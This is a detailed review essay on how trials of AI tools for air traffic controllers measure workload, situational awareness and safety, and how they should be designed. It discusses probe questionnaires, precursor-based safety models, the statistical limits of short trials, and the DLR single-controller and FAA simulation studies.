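Writing good probes takes expert help, and many trials use a questionnaire instead. EUROCONTROL developed two SASHA measures for simulations of new controller tools. In SASHA_L, controllers answer questions during the run, much as they do in SPAM. In SASHA_Q, they complete a questionnaire after the run, which Jeannot and colleagues based on the elements of awareness that controllers had identified as important. In typical items, controllers rate how often they felt ahead of the traffic or were surprised by a call from an aircraft. Researchers usually reverse the scores for unfavourable items, such as surprises, and average the ratings.

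People cannot report what they failed to notice, which limits any self-rating. A controller who never saw a conflict that resolved itself may sincerely report having been ahead of the traffic throughout. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, reports that self-ratings mostly do not correlate with answers to probes. They seem to reflect confidence and workload, and people who have performed well tend to rate their awareness higher afterwards. That evidence concerns other rating scales, but SASHA_Q relies on the same kind of judgement. It is probably more useful for learning when and why controllers felt surprised than for measuring how much they knew.

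Having a trained observer rate the controller during the run can avoid some of these problems. The observer might rate, from 1 to 5, how early the controller anticipates conflicts. However, the observer sees only behaviour, which does not show whether a controller who has not acted has missed a conflict or is deliberately waiting. *Measuring Situation Awareness* found little evidence on the validity of observer scales that rate only awareness. In health care, where most of the studies took place, observers agreed less about awareness than about other skills such as teamwork.

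Researchers can also infer awareness from performance, by planting an error and recording whether and how quickly the controller corrects it. In two of Durso and colleagues' scenarios, pilots read instructions back wrongly or failed to follow them, and a colleague at the next position entered a wrong route in the computer. The instructors caught about half of the errors. The correlation between their performance alone and with the colleague was small and not significant (−0.18), and four scored errors per run is too few to rank anybody. Hunger and colleagues' exercise at DLR used a related sign of awareness, flights that left the sector at the wrong height.

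These measures capture something important in itself without interrupting the controller, but they do not show why the controller missed a readback error. The controller may not have heard the readback, may have heard it without realising it was wrong, or may have judged another problem more urgent.

### Whether the questions change what controllers attend to

Asking a controller a probe question about two aircraft draws attention to them, which may warn the controller of an impending conflict. If there is no impending conflict, the question takes up the controller's time.

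*Reactivity Effects of Situational Awareness SPAM Questionnaires on Enroute ATC* (2026) describes an experiment designed to measure this effect. Fifty psychology students with no experience of air traffic control each worked two 16-minute scenarios containing five planned conflicts. In the first scenario, the researchers telephoned four of five groups every two minutes with three yes-or-no questions. One group was asked only about perception, one only about comprehension, one only about projection, and one about a mixture of the three. The fifth group, the control, received no calls. In the second scenario, all the students received the mixture.

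In the first scenario, the control group left the fewest conflicts unsolved, and the group with questions about projection left the most. The harder questions also took longer to answer, which suggests they took time away from the traffic. The type of question did not affect the students' workload ratings, so a trial that measured only workload would have missed the interference. In the second scenario, the groups no longer differed significantly in unsolved conflicts. Students who had practised on projection questions still took longer to answer, as if they had kept a habit of checking, but they did not control the traffic any better.

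The effect on licensed controllers is probably much smaller, because these students were still learning the task and faced 21 questions in 16 minutes at predictable times. Still, Zhang (2016), in a master's thesis at Arizona State University, found a similar effect among air traffic control students in a realistic simulation. They performed worse just after SPAM questions than just before them or during the same periods of runs without questions. A "ready" signal before each question did not remove the problem. As in the 2026 experiment, Zhang found no significant difference in workload.

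Interrupting controllers with any question may also lower their situational awareness. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) interrupted 44 new graduates about to enter the profession and found that their awareness fell (*Effect of task interruption on the situation awareness of air traffic controllers*).

SAGAT interrupts more abruptly than SPAM, but no aircraft moves during the freeze. In Endsley's review, none of the 11 studies that checked found that SAGAT harmed performance, whereas 6 of 15 found that SPAM harmed performance or raised workload. But *Measuring Situation Awareness* cites other reviews that call SAGAT intrusive, and attributes the disagreement partly to some researchers defining intrusion as worse performance and others as any change in awareness. For example, controllers who expect a memory test might start memorising heights they would normally look up, without controlling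 the traffic any worse.

In a trial of an AI tool, the questions may affect runs with and without the tool differently. A busy controller working without the tool may lose time answering them. When the tool handles most of the flights, the questions may keep an underused controller alert and hide the loss of awareness that the researchers are looking for. Asking questions at random times and mixing all three levels makes it harder for controllers to prepare. Adding some runs without questions, both with and without the tool, would show whether the questions change the result.

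### The folk-model dispute

Some researchers doubt that situational awareness is a scientific concept. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, argue that human factors research relies too much on everyday ideas about the mind. Their main example is complacency, which means trusting automation too readily, but they make the same criticism of situational awareness. In reply, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) defended the concepts of situational awareness, workload and trust.

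Dekker and Hollnagel first object that a folk model replaces one label with another instead of breaking a broad idea into things that researchers can measure. Saying that a controller missed a conflict through "loss of situational awareness" adds little to saying that the controller missed it. Parasuraman and colleagues answer that researchers can measure awareness through behaviour, bodily signals and ratings, and can distinguish it from performance. This seems right for probes, which can distinguish a controller who knew both aircraft's heights but did not expect them to meet from one who never saw one of the aircraft. These two failures suggest different remedies.

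Critics also object that situational awareness is a folk model that nothing could prove wrong. Dekker (2015) repeats this objection in *The danger of losing situation awareness* and cites an earlier warning by John Flach about circular explanations. Investigators conclude that an operator lost awareness because the operator responded badly, and then explain the bad response by the loss of awareness. Parasuraman and colleagues reply that what a person knows can be checked against the true state of the world. A probe avoids the circularity because the simulator already contains the right answer and the controller responds before anybody knows how the run will end. The objection still applies to accident reports that infer the loss of awareness from the accident, and to any trial that counts missed errors as poor awareness and then cites poor awareness as their cause.

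The remaining objection is that such models are easily applied to situations they were never meant to cover. Parasuraman and colleagues point to a large body of experiments, but the number of experiments does not show whether a result from one task applies to another. A trial report is open to this criticism if it says a tool "maintained awareness" based on six questions in light traffic.

Dekker and Hollnagel would rather study what people do than infer what is in their minds. That would avoid much of the argument about situational awareness, but trials would give less early warning of problems. A controller can work for a long time without an accurate picture of the traffic before anything goes wrong, and a simulator run may end before then.

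Endsley's theory implies that people who score higher on situational awareness should generally perform better. Her review reported an average correlation with performance of 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM. But Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) showed in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* that she had averaged only the correlations that were positive and at least close to statistical significance. With 24 participants, the typical number in these studies, a correlation must reach about 0.27 to be even marginally significant, so the averages left out weaker results and were higher than they would have been with them.

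Bakdash and colleagues reanalyzed 38 of the 46 papers and included all 241 correlations reported in them. The average correlation fell to 0.29. Endsley had also counted a paper as a success if it contained at least one significant result. If the true correlation were 0.29, a typical study that tested three independent correlations would count as a success about 79% of the time.

*The validity of situation awareness for performance* (Bakdash and colleagues, 2021), a broader meta-analysis of 678 results from 77 papers, found an average correlation of 0.26 between situational awareness and performance, so differences in awareness account for about 7% of the variation in performance. Individual correlations could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a later meta-analysis of 87 studies, reports a moderate positive link.

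Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, respond that Bakdash's group ignored how particular aspects of awareness logically relate to particular aspects of performance. This is a fair point, because there is no reason to expect memory for call signs to predict how well a controller spaces arrivals, and Durso and colleagues' results suggest that knowledge of the present and knowledge of the future can relate to performance in opposite directions. But researchers have to decide which pairs belong together before they see the data. Choosing pairs afterwards because their correlations were significant makes a positive average almost certain. Endsley and Sasangohar repeat the figure of 0.46 without answering that objection.

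The lower estimates are more credible. They support a link between awareness and performance, but it is too weak and variable for a better awareness score in a trial to prove that controllers performed better, let alone that safety improved.

### When only the tool remembers

These measures all differ in how they treat information that controllers stop remembering because an AI tool stores it. For example, a controller who used to remember the height at which each flight must leave the sector may no longer do so after a few weeks with a tool that displays the heights on request.

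SAGAT, SPAM and SASHA can give different results for a controller who relies on a tool's list instead of remembering the information. In a SAGAT freeze, the controller cannot see the list or answer the question, so the score falls. In a SPAM call, the controller looks at the list and answers correctly in two seconds. On the SASHA questionnaire, the same controller may report feeling well ahead of the traffic. Endsley's definition concerns what a person perceives and understands, which suggests that this controller has lost some awareness. *Broken components versus broken systems*, a reply to Dekker's 2015 article, argues that systems, not people, lose situational awareness. On that view, the controller and the tool together may not have lost any awareness.

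The more useful description depends on what the controller needs the height for. If it matters only when the flight leaves the sector, knowing where to find it is enough, as with a call sign. That is not enough if the controller has to combine the height with other information. Suppose a flight is due to leave at 38,000 feet, and the tool's list shows that another aircraft will cross its path at 36,000. The controller clears the first flight to climb without looking at the list. Every fact needed to foresee the conflict was available at the working position, but nobody had put them together. A tool that compared the two paths and warned the controller in time, rather than just storing the heights, would have supplied the missing projection.

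A controller and an AI tool can reasonably be said to share situational awareness only if the relevant information reaches whoever has to act on it before they have to act. Sharing awareness this way also depends on the tool working, which matters a great deal if the controller may have to take over without it.

The European project AISA, coordinated by the University of Zagreb, tried to give software its own situational awareness. *AI assistant helps air traffic controllers maintain situational awareness*, an article from CORDIS, the EU's research results service, describes how the software turned aviation data into a knowledge graph, a network of facts about objects and the relations between them, and inferred further facts from it. The software used this model to check the output of other tools. For example, if a conflict detector wrongly predicted a conflict between two aircraft, the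 software could detect the contradiction.

The project's coordinator, Tomislav Radisic, reports that in simulations with controllers, the software had no lapses in awareness and reacted to some false outputs that the controllers missed. The article gives no numbers. A lack of lapses is also weaker evidence of awareness in software than in a person, because the software works from the same data that defines the simulated traffic. In a real sector, for example, its data would not show that a pilot was about to ask to fly around a storm, which an experienced controller might well expect.

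The controllers were less satisfied with how they received the information. They generally disliked hearing it as recorded voice messages because they expect only pilots to talk to them, and some found that the messages came too early. The software may have assessed the situation correctly, but the project had not yet found a good way to pass this information on to controllers.

Separate scores for the controller and the software do not measure how well the two complement each other. Suppose researchers check 20 facts about the traffic, and the controller gets 14 right and the software 18. If the software's two errors are among the six facts that the controller also gets wrong, the controller cannot correct them. If they are among the 14 that the controller knows, at least one of the two has each fact right, and the controller has a chance to catch the software's mistakes. Researchers therefore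 need to record which facts each gets wrong and whether the controller gets the correct information in time to use it.

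## Safety indicators when accidents are too rare to count

Lower workload and better awareness matter mostly because they should help controllers keep aircraft apart. Collisions are far too rare to count in a trial. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SESAR Solution PJ10-02a* (2019), a safety assessment of conflict detection aids, sets a limit of one mid-air collision per billion flight hours. A sector with twelve aircraft in it accumulates twelve flight hours every hour, so at this limit it would average one collision in about 83 million hours of operation.

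Researchers instead count events that can lead to accidents. For en route traffic, the EUROCONTROL guidance document *FHA* classifies a mid-air collision as an accident, a separation loss as an incident, and a pair of aircraft in conflict as a critical event that calls for action. Most safety indicators measure how often a conflict turns into a separation loss, or how close it comes to doing so.

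### What researchers count

The main indicator is separation loss, which researchers describe by number, duration and closest distance. If nobody intervened between aircraft A and B in the earlier example, the simulator would log one separation loss lasting 45 seconds, with a closest distance of 3.3 NM and no vertical separation.

Measuring the closest distance takes more care when an aircraft is climbing or descending, because the smallest horizontal and vertical distances may occur at different moments. Hunger and colleagues recorded these two minima for each loss of separation. If a loss begins with two aircraft 4.5 NM and 200 feet apart and ends with them 1 NM and 950 feet apart, the minima are 1 NM and 200 feet, although the aircraft were never that close in both dimensions at once.

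Short-term conflict alerts are more frequent than separation losses. Ground systems issue them when two aircraft are about to lose separation, typically within the next two minutes. An alert may mean that the controller missed the conflict, but it can also go off when the controller has given the right instruction and the aircraft has not yet begun to turn. The number of alerts also depends on the software's settings, so counts are comparable only between runs with the same settings.

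Late detection is measured by how much time is left when the controller notices a conflict. Slowing one aircraft by 20 knots with 15 minutes to go puts it 5 NM further back. With three minutes to go, the same instruction gains only 1 NM, so the controller has to use a turn or a change of altitude instead. Late detection is hard to measure because the log only shows when controllers acted, which may be some time after they noticed the conflict. Hunger and colleagues left out several measures of this kind because they could not reliably identify when a controller began to resolve a conflict.

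Researchers can directly measure how long an alerting tool takes to give its first warning. *AIRHILT* (Garib, Kambhampaty and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated an assistant that detects conflicts by combining speech recognition, camera images and aircraft positions. In simulated runway conflicts, it took an average of about 7.7 seconds to give its first warning, and the speech recognition alone had a delay of about 5.9 seconds. In 7.7 seconds, A and B would close by about 1.3 NM, which matters far more in the last minute before they meet than it does 15 minutes before. A tool that warned about every pair of aircraft would score very well on this measure, so researchers also have to report false alarms.

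A level error occurs when an aircraft is at a height other than the one the controllers agreed. The DLR team allowed 200 feet of tolerance at the sector exit and sorted larger errors by size. An error of more than 1,000 feet is particularly serious because the aircraft may occupy a level that the next controller believes is free.

Missed readback errors are wrong readbacks that the controller does not correct. They are usually measured as a share of the wrong readbacks that pseudo-pilots make on purpose. A missed error can lead directly to an aircraft flying at the wrong level. Blajev (2025), in *NM Top 5 Safety Priorities*, analysed 97 serious en route separation losses that 33 European providers reported for 2024. Nine began with an aircraft deviating from its assigned level, six of them because of miscommunication.

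### The chain from a conflict to a collision

European safety assessments arrange these events in an accident-incident model, which treats a collision as the end of a chain. The earlier events are called precursors. Barriers between them, such as the radar controller or onboard equipment, can stop a situation from getting worse. The SESAR assessment sets a maximum tolerable frequency for each event on the way to a mid-air collision.

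| Event | What stops it from getting worse | Highest tolerable frequency per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict that planning can still remove | Planning and coordination | 1 in 10 |
| Planned conflict that reaches the radar controller | The radar controller resolves it | 1 in 100 |
| Conflict caused by a crew or aircraft deviation | The radar controller resolves it | 1 in 1,000 |
| Imminent separation loss | Last-minute action by the controller | 1 in 10,000 |
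| Imminent collision | Collision avoidance on board | 1 in 100,000 |
| Near mid-air collision | Only the geometry of the two paths | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Mid-air collision | Nothing | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |

If the planner leaves A and B at the same height on crossing tracks, the pair becomes a planned conflict. The radar controller will normally resolve it. If the controller overlooks it, a short-term conflict alert may prompt a last-minute turn. If that fails, onboard equipment tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. If that also fails, the aircraft avoid a collision only by chance.

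The frequencies in the table are maximums set for designers, not measurements. Blajev's analysis applies a similar model to real incidents and shows where the 97 serious losses stopped. Controllers' last-minute action ended 20 of them, and collision avoidance on board ended 31. In 24 others, the aircraft got past one or more barriers but did not need the next one. Four stopped at the start of the chain. In the other 18, every barrier had failed and only luck, which the model calls "Providence", was left to prevent a collision. These figures do not give the failure rate of each barrier, because the sample leaves out the many milder incidents that the early barriers stopped.

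The SESAR model goes further and breaks each barrier down into the ways it can fail. It multiplies the probabilities of two problems if a barrier fails only when both occur together, and adds them if either is enough, according to a review by SafeOPS, a European project that was developing a tool to predict missed approaches.

Multiplying the failure rates is valid only when the two failures are independent, and a controller's failures may depend on the tool. Suppose a controller working alone misses 2% of conflicts and a detection tool misses 1%. If the failures are independent, both miss 0.02% of conflicts, or one in 5,000. If the controller has come to rely on the tool and overlooks half of the conflicts it does not show, both miss 0.5%. This is 25 times as many, though still fewer than the controller would miss alone. The SESAR assessment also depends on whether the failures are independent,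 because it lists the controller's own radar scan as a safeguard against a tool that misleads the controller into missing a conflict.

SafeOPS also noted that some of the model's probabilities are only estimates and that others do not exist. It described two rival approaches, Erik Hollnagel's FRAM and Nancy Leveson's STAMP. In FRAM, a large effect can arise when small, normal variations in people's work happen to combine. In STAMP, an accident can result from interactions between parts that all work as intended. Both can draw attention to hazards that a chain-of-failures model leaves out, such as a correct warning that arrives while the controller is solving another problem. But both are qualitative, so neither can be used to estimate whether a tool makes a collision more or less likely.

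### Why fewer precursors may not mean fewer accidents

Researchers use the model in trials to justify inferring changes in rare events from changes in frequent ones. If a tool reduces the number of precursors, it should also reduce the number of accidents. The SESAR assessment uses this reasoning to predict that with better detection aids, fewer conflicts will go undetected, which will reduce risk further along the chain.

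The inference from fewer precursors to fewer accidents holds if the tool leaves the mix of precursors and the later barriers roughly as they were. It can fail badly for a tool that prevents many small errors and occasionally causes a large one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a million hours of sector work without the tool bring 100,000 minor separation losses, each with a one in 10 million chance of ending in a collision. The expected number of collisions is 0.01. The tool prevents 90% of these losses, reducing the figure to 0.001. But five times in the million hours, the software drops an aircraft from its list and the controller, who relies on the list, does not notice. If each of these cases has a one in 100 chance of ending in a collision, they add 0.05. The expected number of collisions is then 0.051, about five times the figure without the tool, even though separation losses have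 fallen by about 90%.

A 40-hour trial would have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of including any of the five dangerous cases, so the tool would look like a great success.

Blajev's incidents show that the most common precursor is not always the one that comes closest to a collision. In 50 of the 97 cases, a controller cleared one aircraft into the path of another nearby that the controller had overlooked, which EUROCONTROL calls a blind spot. None of these 50 reached Providence, the point at which only luck prevents a collision. Another 27 cases began with an aircraft entering restricted airspace, and 17 of those reached Providence. A tool that prevented every blind spot would have cut the number of serious losses by about half, but it would have prevented none of the 18 cases that reached Providence. The tool would still have been valuable, because in 28 of the blind spot cases the aircraft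 had got past every barrier that depends on a controller.

Existing displays may already contribute to rare, large errors of this kind. In 17 of the blind spot cases, the aircraft involved appeared in the colour that marks flights of no concern to the controller. In 11 of those, all the barriers on the ground failed. A tool that highlights only a few aircraft could have a similar effect if it fails to highlight one that needs the controller's attention.

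Safety assessments try to cover such cases by considering separately what happens when a tool works and when it fails. For a tool that misleads the radar controller into missing a conflict, the SESAR assessment starts from the tolerable frequency of an imminent separation loss, 1 in 10,000 flight hours. It divides this by 25, the maximum number of hazards it allows for at that level of severity, and by 2, a factor for how far the effects might spread. The result is

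0.0001 / (25 × 2) = 0.000002

or one such case in 500,000 flight hours. With twelve aircraft in the sector, that is one in about 42,000 hours of work. Evidence that a tool meets this objective has to come mainly from analysis and testing of the software, because the hours a controller can spend in a simulator are far too few.

### What forty hours without a separation loss can show

Suppose controllers work 40 simulated hours with a tool and no aircraft lose separation. If losses occur at random at an average rate of λ an hour, the probability of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*). The upper limit on the rate, at 95% confidence, is the value of λ at which a clean record would turn up only 5% of the time:

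e^(−40λ) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3/40 = 0.075 an hour

This limit is about one loss every 13 hours, so the trial shows only that separation losses with the tool are probably rarer than that. A single loss in the 40 hours would raise the limit to about 0.12 an hour. The formula assumes that the hours are independent. If a few controllers each work the same traffic several times, the hours resemble one another and the true limit is higher.

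Comparing this with real traffic requires a rough estimate. EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Overview* (2026) reports 11.1 million flights in 2025, 4.1% more than in 2024, so there were about 10.7 million in 2024. If each flight spent an hour and a half en route, the total was about 16 million en route hours. Blajev's 97 serious losses then work out to about one per 165,000 flight hours. For a sector with twelve aircraft at a time, that is roughly one per 14,000 hours of work.

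A trial would have to run for about 41,000 hours without a serious loss of separation to show with 95% confidence that the rate with the tool was no higher than the rate without it. That is three times the average interval between serious losses without the tool, and one simulator running eight hours a day would take 14 years to complete it.

The estimate could easily be wrong by a large factor. The 33 providers and the flight count may not cover the same airspace, and the hour and a half is an assumption. The 97 cases also include only serious separation losses, whereas a simulator records every loss, however slight. But even if losses of all kinds were 100 times as frequent as serious ones, a trial would need about 410 hours, ten times as many as in the example.

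A short trial provides almost no evidence about whether a tool makes serious losses more or less likely. At a rate of one serious loss per 14,000 hours, 40 hours of ordinary traffic would pass without one 99.7% of the time. If the tool doubled the risk, that figure would fall only to 99.4%.

### Scripted conflicts

Researchers partly get around this by scripting frequent problems into the traffic. For example, two aircraft might come into conflict every five minutes, which gives 480 conflicts in 40 hours. If the controllers resolve them all, the same rule gives an upper bound of 3/480, or about 0.6%, on the probability of losing separation in such a conflict.

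A limit per conflict is more useful than a limit per hour. In the SESAR table, the tolerable frequency falls from 1 in 100 for a planned conflict to 1 in 10,000 for an imminent separation loss, so the radar controller can let about one planned conflict in 100 become an imminent loss. A trial could feasibly support that figure with 300 scripted conflicts and no losses. To convert the result into a rate per hour, researchers have to multiply it by how often such conflicts occur in real traffic. The scripted conflicts may also be easier or harder than real ones.

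Scripting also makes the work less realistic. Controllers who meet a problem every five minutes expect the next one, so they may be more alert than on a quiet night, when an overlooked conflict is a greater concern. They may also be busier than they would ever be in practice. A script also contains only the failures its writers thought of. Garib and colleagues built six families of conflict scenarios, with variations in noise, visibility and traffic, because data on real failures is scarce. They describe the gap between simulated and actual incidents as a significant remaining challenge.

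The level errors at DLR show how much a simulation's setup can inflate an error count. In the busier baseline runs, an average of ten aircraft per 47-minute run left the sector at the wrong height, mainly because the pseudo-pilots and simulated neighbouring controllers had been told not to help. In reality, a pilot who was still too high would probably have asked for a lower level, and the next sector's controller would have called to complain. When the team ran the same traffic with no controller, 27 aircraft left at the wrong height. The controllers had prevented well over half of the errors built into the traffic, which is a more meaningful result than the ten that remained.

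### Comparing with a target or with a baseline

Safety assessment can be absolute or relative. An absolute assessment compares the estimated risk with a fixed target. ICAO's *NAT Annual Safety Report* (2024), from the UN's civil aviation organisation, does this for the North Atlantic. Traffic there reached a record 2.25 million flight hours, and the region did not fully meet some of its target levels of safety. At a rate of one collision per billion flight hours, that much traffic each year would result in a collision about once every 440 years, so counting collisions could not show whether the region had met such a target. Analysts instead use a mathematical model to estimate the risk from how often and how far aircraft stray from their assigned heights and tracks.

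A relative assessment compares the new way of working with one that people already accept as safe. Hunger and colleagues chose this approach because an absolute assessment needs an analytical model and gives highly uncertain results. They note that a comparison gives only a qualitative answer. It can suggest that traffic is safer with the tool than without it, but not that the traffic is safe enough.

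The main advantage of comparing runs with and without the tool is that many of the simulator's faults affect both. If unhelpful pseudo-pilots triple the number of level errors in both, the ratio between the two stays the same. The comparison does not correct for faults that affect one more than the other, such as a script full of the conflicts that the tool detects best.

The comparison also depends on the baseline being safe, but a simulated baseline can be much less safe than the real operation it represents. In the DLR baseline runs, separation losses occurred about 0.8 times an hour. That is over 100 times the European rate estimated above, even if only one in 100 real losses is serious. The sector was new to these controllers and the traffic contained planned conflicts, so the figure doesn't reflect their normal work. But a tool that does better than this baseline may have made up for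 the controllers' unfamiliarity with the sector, and might help less where they know it well.

### Severity and thresholds

A simple count of separation losses gives the same weight to two aircraft that pass 4.8 NM apart on diverging tracks as to two that meet head-on and miss by half a mile. Severity scores try to correct for this. European providers grade incidents on a scale whose most serious classes are A and B. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, sets out a method for separation losses that includes a score for the risk of collision. Hunger and colleagues point out that, besides distance, it matters whether the controller had the situation under control or the aircraft missed each other by chance.

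The number of separation losses and their average severity can move in opposite directions. The Swiss regulator FOCA received 25% more reports of separation losses per 10,000 flights in 2024 than in 2023, while the average severity of those losses fell. Part of the increase came from a new reporting category for aircraft that follow too closely in the wake turbulence of a larger one. If staff also report more of the minor losses, the count rises and the average severity falls even though the traffic is no less safe. A simulator avoids the reporting problem because it records every loss, but average severity can still mislead, because a tool that prevents only the mildest losses raises the average for those that remain.

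Severity scores also require judgement about what might have happened. EASA's *Annual Safety Review 2025* (2025) ranks risks by estimating the worst outcome each event could have had and how likely that outcome was. It describes the method as still quite new and the data as limited. In a trial, experts who score losses of separation should therefore not know which runs used the tool.

The threshold for counting a loss of separation can change a study's result. The DLR team ignored losses in which the aircraft were always at least 800 feet apart vertically, although the minimum is 1,000, because an aircraft may legitimately show a height up to 200 feet from its assigned level. This rule reduced the count from nine to seven in the baseline runs and from five to none in the tool runs.

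The rule is reasonable. The losses it removed all had at least 988 feet of vertical separation, at most 12 feet short of the minimum, while those it kept had 733 feet or less. Any threshold between those two figures would have given the same result. But reporting "none" gives a very different impression of a tool from reporting "five". Researchers can avoid suspicion of choosing the more flattering count if they set the threshold before the first run and publish the results with and without it.

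## What a comparison with and without the tool isolates

The effect of an AI tool is the difference between what happens when a controller handles some traffic with the tool and what would happen if the same controller handled the same traffic without it, with nothing else changed. Nobody can observe both, because after the first run the controller is more practised, perhaps more tired, and has already seen the traffic. Researchers can only approximate the comparison, and their conclusions depend on what else changed along with the tool.

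### The same controller and the same traffic

Suppose, with invented figures, that a tool lowers each of twelve controllers' workload ratings by 0.3 on the five-point scale. If researchers give the tool to six of them and compare the two groups, differences in how controllers rate the same traffic can hide this effect. If the standard deviation between controllers is 0.7, the averages of two groups of six will typically differ by about 0.4 through chance alone, which is more than the effect of the tool.

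In a within-subject design, all twelve controllers work both with and without the tool. The researchers compare each controller's two ratings, so a habit of giving high ratings cancels out. If the change in rating has a standard deviation of 0.3 across controllers, the average change will typically be wrong by less than 0.1.

The design that gives this precision can also introduce a practice effect, because every controller has to do one version first. Let *T* be the true effect of the tool and *L* the improvement from having already done a run. Controllers who start without the tool show a benefit of *T* + *L*, and those who start with it show *T* − *L*. If half start each way, which researchers call counterbalancing, the average is *T*. Seven controllers can't be split evenly, and having four start one way and three the other leaves an error of *L*/7.

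Counterbalancing also assumes that practice helps equally whichever condition comes first. A controller who starts with a conflict detection tool may learn from it where the routes cross, and then do unusually well without it. The trial would then underestimate how much the tool helps a controller who has never used it.

Using the same traffic in both runs removes another source of luck, but controllers may remember it. In the DLR exercise with one controller instead of two, Hunger and colleagues kept the flight plans and changed the call signs. Each controller in a pair handled the busy traffic three times, once as radar controller, once as planner and once alone, so the new call signs had to disguise it well. Even a controller who doesn't recognise the traffic may have learned where problems tend to develop. Researchers can instead prepare several traffic samples of similar difficulty and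 rotate them between the two conditions, but matching the difficulty is hard.

### Practice, novelty and the wish to please

Controllers usually know their ordinary system well but are new to the tool. The DLR controllers had only one day of preparation. *Optimization of Air Traffic Control Information Presentation* (Zingale, Woroch and colleagues, 2021) describes an FAA study that gave sixteen controllers a week of practice before a week of test runs. Even so, the participants said they used the new tools more as they became familiar with them. A short trial may therefore underestimate the benefits of a tool that takes practice to use well.

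Novelty can also make a tool look better than it is. People may concentrate harder on something new, and a habit of relying on it takes time to form. Two days of test runs are unlikely to show what happens once controllers have stopped checking the tool's output.

Practice also affects the comparison within the trial. In Hunger and colleagues' published schedule, the baseline runs came first, fourth and last of seven, so a steady improvement over the two days would cancel out. But improvement is usually fastest at the start, which would make the first baseline run look worse than it should. The team varied the order of the scenarios between pairs and considers that this ruled out bias, but with three pairs and one further controller, it probably only reduced the bias.

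Controllers also know whether the tool is on. If the people running the trial built it, participants may rate it kindly or try harder when using it. Ratings are the easiest results to influence, though extra effort can also prevent separation losses. In a trial of whether one controller can replace two, the bias could run the other way, since participants may not like what a good result would mean for their profession. One group in the FAA study gave the lowest possible workload rating to 97% of the prompts, and the researchers discarded its ratings. Neutral instructions help, as does having someone score the recordings without knowing which runs used the tool.

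### The DLR single-controller exercise

Hunger and colleagues ran their exercise in autumn 2023 and published the main results in April 2025. The seven controllers were all men from Germany and Austria, with an average of 8.6 years in the job. Six took part in pairs, and the seventh worked with an air traffic expert. They controlled one of the EUROCONTROL Maastricht centre's sectors over north-west Germany.

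The researchers set traffic at either 40% or 80% of declared capacity, the most aircraft a sector may accept in a given period. They stopped at 80% because they expected it to feel like full capacity in an unfamiliar sector.

In the baseline runs, a radar controller and a planner shared the work and spoke to pilots by radio. In the tool runs, one controller worked alone with six tools. These highlighted aircraft that needed attention, accepted neighbouring sectors' requests if they caused no conflict, and listed flights by the time left before handover. They also shaded areas where traffic would become dense, played sounds for events such as a height change the controller had yet to give, and proposed new routes on request. The highlighting and the automatic acceptance follow fixed rules, and the paper doesn't describe any of the six as learning from data. Every aircraft in the tool runs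 could also receive the most common instructions by data link.

All seven controllers worked both levels of traffic alone and served once as radar controller in the busy baseline traffic. Each pair worked the light baseline traffic only once, so there were 11 baseline runs and 14 tool runs. *Lesson Learned*, an earlier paper on the exercise by Hunger, Christoffels and colleagues (2024), reports 21 runs and seven tools, and the 2025 paper does not explain the difference.

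| Result | Baseline, 40% traffic | Tool, 40% traffic | Baseline, 80% traffic | Tool, 80% traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Separation losses, total | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Controller's radio time per run, in seconds | 395 | 48 | 608 | 55 |
| Flights leaving at the wrong height, per run | 4.3 | 5.8 | 10 | 9.3 |
| Of these, errors of more than 1,000 feet | 3.3 | 4.6 | 6 | 6.6 |

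The losses in the table exclude those with at least 800 feet of vertical separation throughout. The height errors in light traffic come from only three baseline runs and five tool runs, because the coordination system failed in the others.

The controllers rated their workload at 2.4 out of 5 on average, with no significant difference between baseline and tool runs. They answered the rating prompts faster in the tool runs, after 6.6 seconds instead of 8.3. Flight distances hardly changed.

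In busy traffic, the total number of height errors fell slightly with the tools, but errors of more than 1,000 feet rose from 6 to 6.6 per run. In light traffic, both rose. None of these differences was significant. Hunger and colleagues plausibly suggest that errors rose in light traffic because the highlighting tool did not cover exit heights, while in the baseline runs the planner was there to catch mistakes. The package may have protected controllers well against conflicts but less well against errors that a colleague would have noticed.

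### Staffing, data link and tools changed together

The fall from six separation losses to none in busy traffic combines several effects. If removing the planner added four losses, data link prevented seven and the tools prevented three, the total change would be 4 − 7 − 3 = −6, as observed. But the total would also be −6 if data link prevented ten and the tools none, or if data link prevented eleven and the tools caused one. The exercise provides no evidence for one of these sets of figures over another.

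The fall in radio time almost certainly comes from data link, and the 55 seconds exclude time spent composing messages. Hunger and colleagues call data link the main reason for the benefits to workload, situational awareness and safety. They also assume that the highlighting tool in particular prevented separation losses. Both may be true, but the exercise had no runs with data link and without the tools.

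The simulated data link also got faster replies than the real one does. Pseudo-pilots answered messages about as quickly as radio calls, whereas the usual response time today is two minutes, according to the paper.

Even the scripted problems differed. In the baseline runs, pilots read some instructions back wrongly or not at all. The tool runs had data-link failures instead, which the system marked in the aircraft's label. The researchers judged that both added about the same workload, but a wrong readback is easier to miss because the controller has to catch it by ear as the pilot speaks, while a marked label stays on the screen.

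Four conditions would separate the changes reasonably well:

- two controllers with radio only
- two controllers with data link
- one controller with data link
- one controller with data link and the tools

Each step between the four conditions changes only one of staffing, data link and tools, and the last step measures what the tools do for a controller working alone. The tools might do less for a pair of controllers, so measuring their effect fully would require testing all eight combinations. Four conditions would already be a lot for a trial with seven people.

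The DLR design suits a provider that would introduce the whole package at once and wants to know whether it could replace the second controller. But the design measures only the package's combined effect, so no part of the result can safely be attributed to the tools.

### An FAA study that varied staffing by itself

Zingale and colleagues kept the tools on in every test run and varied the staffing. Their sixteen controllers came from nine US centres. Eight had five or fewer years of experience, seven had 15 or more, and one had 8.5. Each worked as radar controller alone in some runs and with a radar associate (the US counterpart of the planner) in others. The order of staffing and traffic levels varied between groups.

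The new tools included conflict warnings on the radar controller's display, suggested reroutes, speed advice to help flights meet arrival times, and electronic coordination with other sectors. Half the aircraft had data link. The study had no runs without the new tools. The report's title calls it a "baseline simulation", meaning a baseline for later redesigns of the tools.

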